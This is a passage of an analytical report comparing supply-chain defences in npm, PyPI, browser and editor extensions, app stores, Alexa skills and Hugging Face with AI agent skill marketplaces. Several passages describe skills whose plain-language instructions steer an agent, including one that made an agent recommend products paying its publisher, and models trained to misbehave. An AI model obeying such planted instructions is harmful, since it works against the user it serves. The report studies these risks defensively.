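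Automated releases are another gap, since a program can't enter a code from a phone. npm therefore let publishers create tokens that skip the second factor, and a worm that finds one can use it to publish immediately. According to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026), npm aims to end direct publishing with these tokens in January 2027. Publishers who still need a token can use one that only submits a release for a maintainer's approval.

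Trusted publishing, described earlier, doesn't require a permanent token. At the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects used it, and it accounted for over 20% of files uploaded in the previous year. But the OpenJS Foundation, which supports major JavaScript projects, argued that trusted publishing in its existing form wouldn't have prevented Shai-Hulud. Maintainers could still publish with old-style tokens, and somebody who took over an account could turn trusted publishing off.

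*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 1,654 npm packages that attackers had compromised between April 2023 and September 2026. Before the attack, only 289 (17.5%) had ever published a release with provenance or through a trusted publisher. In separate samples of regularly updated npm packages, 51.4% of popular ones and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones had provenance.

The data can't establish that packages with provenance are safer, because fewer packages had it in 2023 and about half of the 289 come from just two campaigns. They do show that trusted publishing isn't sufficient to prevent malicious releases. Attackers released 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the projects' own trusted publishers, which would have made the releases look legitimate.

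Trusted publishing also had a flaw. Rojas (2026), in *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8*, reports that npm identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. If a project abandoned a repository, somebody else could claim the name and publish as the project. Researchers found more than 1,500 exposed packages in October 2026. GitHub responded by making new trusted publishing configurations expire if nobody successfully publishes with them within two days, according to Smith (2026) in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*.

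Santos-Grueiro also tested an optional pnpm rule that refuses any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. The rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases, all from packages that had previously published such evidence. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence, such as provenance from a repository they controlled.

The rule also blocked legitimate updates. It stopped the latest versions of 16 of npm's 1,000 most-downloaded packages from installing. A single release caused 14 of those failures. It was a security fix for the semver package, which a maintainer had published by hand in 2023. A skill registry that treated missing provenance as a sign of attack would probably have this problem more often, because so few skills have any provenance.

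### Waiting before installing

Waiting before installing an update seems to work better. The 41 malicious releases came from 12 attacks in which somebody used stolen credentials to update an existing package. They stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. An installer that refused every release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. Nobody knows when the registry removed the remaining one. The earlier assumption that others would discover 80% of malicious updates during Tom's one-week delay looks cautious by comparison.

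However, these attacks were on packages that many people watch, and such a collection is less likely to include attacks that took a long time to discover. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service and stayed up from March 2021 to November 2024. A seven-day wait would not have stopped it, and an obscure skill is more like that package than like axios.

A delay can protect users without making someone else the first victim, because it gives security companies time to scan new packages, which they do without installing them on a working machine. But scanners can miss even known malware. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that four npm releases in September 2026 contained a version of the Shai-Hulud worm that researchers had already documented, and that npm's own scanning missed it.

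Few projects used Dependabot's waiting period for dependency updates when they had to turn it on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Ten months after GitHub introduced the option, 135 of them (9%) had adopted it, usually for seven days. Many did so because a security tool had warned them that the setting was missing. None of the 135 had dropped it entirely by the end of the study, which suggests the delay caused them little trouble. About three months later, GitHub made a three-day wait the default.

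pnpm's default 24-hour wait lets a newer version through if no older one fits the request. Santos-Grueiro recommends that users set the delay themselves, which makes it strict. Since October 2026, GitHub has been testing a firewall for companies that can block known malware and brand-new versions of npm packages (Zorz (2026), in *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*). It checks requests from both people and coding agents.

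Some developers think delays are the wrong tool. In the discussion that InfoQ summarises, a commenter called lrvick described paying $8 for the expired email domain of an npm package's only author. lrvick could have used it to reset the author's password and send code to about 70,000 companies. A 72-hour freeze wouldn't have helped, because the real author was no longer reading that email. lrvick wants authors to sign their packages, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. Another commenter, acdha, replied that Linux distributions are safer because few people can publish updates and users get them after a delay.

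Santos-Grueiro's figures support acdha's point about delays, but they don't measure the effect of author signatures. A signing key on a laptop is one more secret a worm can steal, while a key on a separate device would be much harder to misuse. PyPI has dealt with the $8 problem more directly by regularly checking for expired domains.

The account freeze could have slowed the axios attack, because the attacker changed the account's email address, but another attacker could avoid the freeze by leaving the address unchanged.

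### How many people malicious packages reach

Even a fast removal can come too late for a popular package. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an attacker used a leaked token to release malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for working with language models. PyPI quarantined them in less than a day, but by then users had downloaded them about 119,000 times. Around 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs didn't specify a version, so they got the newest one. By comparison, the package that stole Amazon passwords had 37,100 downloads in more than three and a half years.

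Typical malicious packages reach far fewer people. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a scan of 8,249 new PyPI packages in early 2024. PyPI confirmed that 219 were malicious, and these were downloaded 39,420 times in three months, or about 180 times each. Some of those downloads will have come from scanners and mirror sites, not victims. Liu and colleagues cite an older study in which 74.8% of malicious PyPI packages reached end users.

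PyPI can quarantine a suspicious project, which stops people from installing it while staff investigate. If it turns out to be harmless, they can restore it. In 2025, PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, it did this with one full-time safety employee, a handful of volunteer administrators and reports from outsiders.

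That is encouraging for a registry like ClawHub, although security companies do much of PyPI's detection for free. Mirrors, the sites that copy PyPI, are still a problem. *Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages on them, just as deleted skills survive in GitHub forks.

Scanning for malicious code can also take little work. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector that examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. It found 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms a day, so about 55% of its flags were correct, compared with one in 18 for the hypothetical skill scanner described earlier.

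The difference comes mainly from the false-alarm rate. The team set the detector to flag only about 0.1% of harmless packages and accepted that it would miss some malicious ones. A skills registry could make the same choice. But a code scanner can look for behaviour that is rare in harmless packages, such as hiding a web address in scrambled text, whereas instructions to read a file or run a command are normal in skills.

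### Browser and code-editor extensions

Google uses automated checks and human reviewers to vet extensions before they appear in the Chrome Web Store. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) studied extensions that Google later removed. Those containing malware had been in the store for an average of 380 days, and vulnerable ones for 1,248 days. Users didn't rate the bad extensions noticeably lower than the good ones.

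Google responded that malware made up less than 1% of installs from the store in 2024. This can be consistent with the earlier findings, because a small share of a huge number of installs is still a lot of people, and the 380-day figure covers only extensions that Google eventually caught. Koc and colleagues cite another study that found many rule-breaking extensions resembled ones Google had already reviewed. A skill registry could search for near copies of removed items with little effort.

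Chrome also warns users about powerful permissions when they install an extension. If an update needs a permission that would trigger a new warning, Chrome turns the extension off until the user agrees. An update that misuses existing permissions doesn't require new agreement, which gives attackers a reason to steal or buy established extensions.

The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension that saved memory by pausing unused tabs, had about two million users when its developer sold it in 2020. The new owner added tracking code, and Google removed the extension in February 2021. In December 2024, a phishing attack on an employee of the security company Cyberhaven let attackers release a malicious version of its extension, which had about 400,000 users. The malicious version passed Google's review, was available for about a day, and reached users through automatic updates.

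Under the current standard for Chrome extensions, an extension must contain all the code it runs and can't fetch more from a website, so what Google reviews is more likely to match what users get. AIR's test skill, which sent agents to a web page that AIR later changed, would have broken a similar rule for skills.

Code-editor extensions have fewer limits. An extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's editor, normally runs with all of the user's rights, much like a script in a skill. Kurmi (2026), in *5 Supply Chain Attacks in 48 Hours*, reports that in May 2026 attackers breached GitHub through a poisoned Visual Studio Code extension with 2.2 million installs, a figure that doesn't measure the number of victims. The case shows that even a company that runs a package registry can be compromised this way.

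In October 2025, a worm called GlassWorm spread through Open VSX, an independent marketplace that several AI code editors use. It hid its code in invisible characters, stole developers' tokens and used them to infect more extensions. Koi counted about 35,800 downloads. The marketplace's operators replied that bots had inflated the figure, so the number of victims is uncertain.

### Phone app stores

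Apple and Google do more than any skill marketplace to check publishers and their products. Developers pay Apple $99 a year or Google a one-time $25 fee, and must verify their identity. Apple says its staff and systems reviewed more than 7.7 million app submissions in 2024 and rejected over 1.9 million, about a quarter. Google says it blocked 2.36 million rule-breaking apps from its Play store that year and banned more than 158,000 developer accounts.

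These figures show how much work the stores do, but not how well they do it. Many rejected apps were faulty or violated privacy rules without being malicious, and a developer may have submitted the same app several times. To show how well they catch malicious apps, the stores would also need to publish how many they approved by mistake.

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021), an independent study of data from 12 million Android devices, found that the Play store supplied 87% of app installs but only 67% of unwanted ones, a category that includes malware and aggressive advertising. Based on these shares, an install from elsewhere was about 3.3 times as likely to be unwanted as one from the Play store. Some of that gap may reflect the habits of people who install apps from other sources, but it is reasonable evidence that a controlled store helps. Most unwanted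 installs still came from the Play store because most people get their apps there.

Phones also isolate apps from each other. A calculator app can't normally read a banking app's files, and it needs the user's permission to use the camera or contacts. If the math-calculator skill described earlier had been a phone app, it could have stolen far less.

Sandboxing is less useful when the user grants the access an attacker needs. In February 2025, the security company Kaspersky reported that apps in Apple's App Store and Google Play were searching users' photos for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. The infected apps on Google Play had more than 242,000 downloads. Some asked for access to photos when the user opened a customer-support chat, where the request would have seemed natural.

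Asking users more questions doesn't reliably protect them. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of people paid attention to Android's permission screen when installing an app, and only 3% could correctly answer all the questions about what the permissions meant. Android has since moved most requests to the moment when an app needs the access. This gives users more context, but an attacker can still choose a convincing moment to ask, as the photo thefts showed.

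Identity checks alone have a limited effect. A $25 fee would have done little to deter the ClawHavoc attackers, but they would have had to pay it again for each new account after a ban, and a verified name would have given the police a lead.

### Alexa skills

The older product most like an AI skill may be a skill for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The developer's code usually runs on a separate server, as with a remote MCP server, and Amazon reviews the skill before publishing it. In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), Lentzsch and colleagues examined 90,194 skills from seven countries' stores.

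Researchers found that developers could publish Alexa skills under any company's name, so a skill that seemed to come from a bank might have come from someone else. Developers could also change the code on their servers after Amazon approved a skill, for example to ask users for personal information. Amazon had no new version to review because nothing in the store had changed. About 23% of the skills that requested sensitive data didn't fully disclose this in their privacy policies.

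The initial review was also weak. In 2020, another team submitted 234 skills that broke Amazon's rules, including some aimed at children, and eventually got all of them approved.

Lentzsch and colleagues found no substantial real-world abuse of Alexa skill names that sound like those of other skills, even though such names could get Alexa to open the wrong skill. So a weakness in a marketplace doesn't always lead to many attacks. But an Alexa skill could steal little beyond what people said to it, while an agent's skill may have access to all of a user's files.

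These studies are several years old, and Amazon may have fixed some of the problems. It is still hard to prevent publishers from changing what their software does after approval when they control the server, as with remote MCP servers.

### Model files on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a site where people share AI models. A model consists mostly of numbers, but for years people usually stored those numbers in pickle, a Python format that can also contain commands. A program that loads a malicious pickle file runs the commands in it.

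Hugging Face has tried to detect bad files and to replace the pickle format. It scans uploads with several tools and shows the results. By April 2025, one tool, from the security company Protect AI, had checked 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. As with skills, these flags are not confirmed attacks. In February 2025, ReversingLabs found two malicious models that the site hadn't marked as unsafe. Their pickle files were deliberately damaged, so the site's scanner couldn't read them properly, but the harmful commands still ran before Python detected the damage.

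The replacement format, safetensors, stores only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. It can't hold commands, so loading a file safely doesn't depend on a scanner recognising an attack. But *PickleBall* (2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. In January 2025, PyTorch, a widely used library for AI models, began blocking most commands in pickle files by default, which protects people who still use that format.

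A model in a safe format can still be untrustworthy, because somebody may have trained it to misbehave. A skill with no scripts poses a similar risk, because an agent may carry out whatever instructions its text contains.

### An old problem or a new one

Skill marketplaces are arguably repeating the history of package registries. Attackers steal accounts, imitate popular names and add malware to working software. The fake prerequisites in ClawHub's skills often installed ordinary password stealers. Koc and colleagues observe that extension marketplaces have repeatedly outgrown the systems meant to make them trustworthy. On this view, ClawHub mainly needs to quickly copy what PyPI already does.

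Liu and colleagues, however, name two differences from older ecosystems: a skill has the user's permissions from the start, and its harmful part can be written in ordinary language. Koc and colleagues call research on malicious packages necessary background but not a sufficient model for skills. The money-radar skill made an agent recommend products that earned its publisher money, but it contained no malware for a package scanner to find.

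npm's change to setup scripts illustrates the difference. The installer can turn these scripts off because a package lists them in a fixed place. In a skill, a setup step is a sentence among other sentences. To block only the harmful steps, a harness would have to judge what the skill is for and what the user wanted.

A malicious package also does much the same thing on every machine of the same type, but models differ in which instructions they follow. Testing a skill in one harness therefore gives weaker evidence of how it will behave in others than testing a package on one machine gives for similar machines.

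Each side has a point about some of these methods. Protecting accounts, pinning versions, delaying updates and removing known copies all depend on who published a file and whether it has changed, so they work the same way whether the file contains code or English. Scanning, review and permissions need much more adaptation because they depend on what the item does.

| Measure | Evidence of effect | Cost | Does it carry over to plain-language items? |
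|---|---|---|---|
| Required two-factor login | Malware on PyPI fell 43% in 2025, but there are other possible causes | Low | Yes, against stolen accounts; no, against dishonest publishers |
| Trusted publishing and provenance | Removes permanent tokens, but 119 malicious npm versions came through it | Setup for every project | Yes, with the same limits |
| Waiting before updates | Seven days would have kept out 40 of 41 hijacked releases | Low, but delays urgent fixes | Partly: someone must examine the text, and linked pages can change later |
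| Blocking setup scripts | Closes the npm worms' usual way in; size of the effect unknown | Breaks some honest packages | Barely: a setup step can be an ordinary sentence |
| Quarantine and fast removal | PyPI handled 92% of malware reports within a day | One full-time employee, plus volunteers | Yes, but intent is harder to judge and copies survive |
| Automated scanning | On PyPI, about 55% of one detector's flags were correct | A few flags to check each day | Partly: harmful and honest instructions can look alike |
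| Review before listing | Mixed: fewer unwanted installs from Google Play, but Chrome malware lasted 380 days on average | High | Yes, if reviewers judge instructions as well as code |
| Identity checks and fees | Little direct evidence | $25 to $99 per developer, plus staff | Yes, mainly to make bans count |
| Ban on fetching outside code | Little direct evidence | Publishers must bundle everything | Yes, if it also covers outside instructions |
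| Sandboxing and permissions | Phones keep apps out of each other's files, but users approve harmful requests | Some features need exceptions | Partly: an agent can misuse access that its job requires |
| Formats without code | Loading a safetensors file can't run commands | Converting old files | No: the text itself can be the attack |
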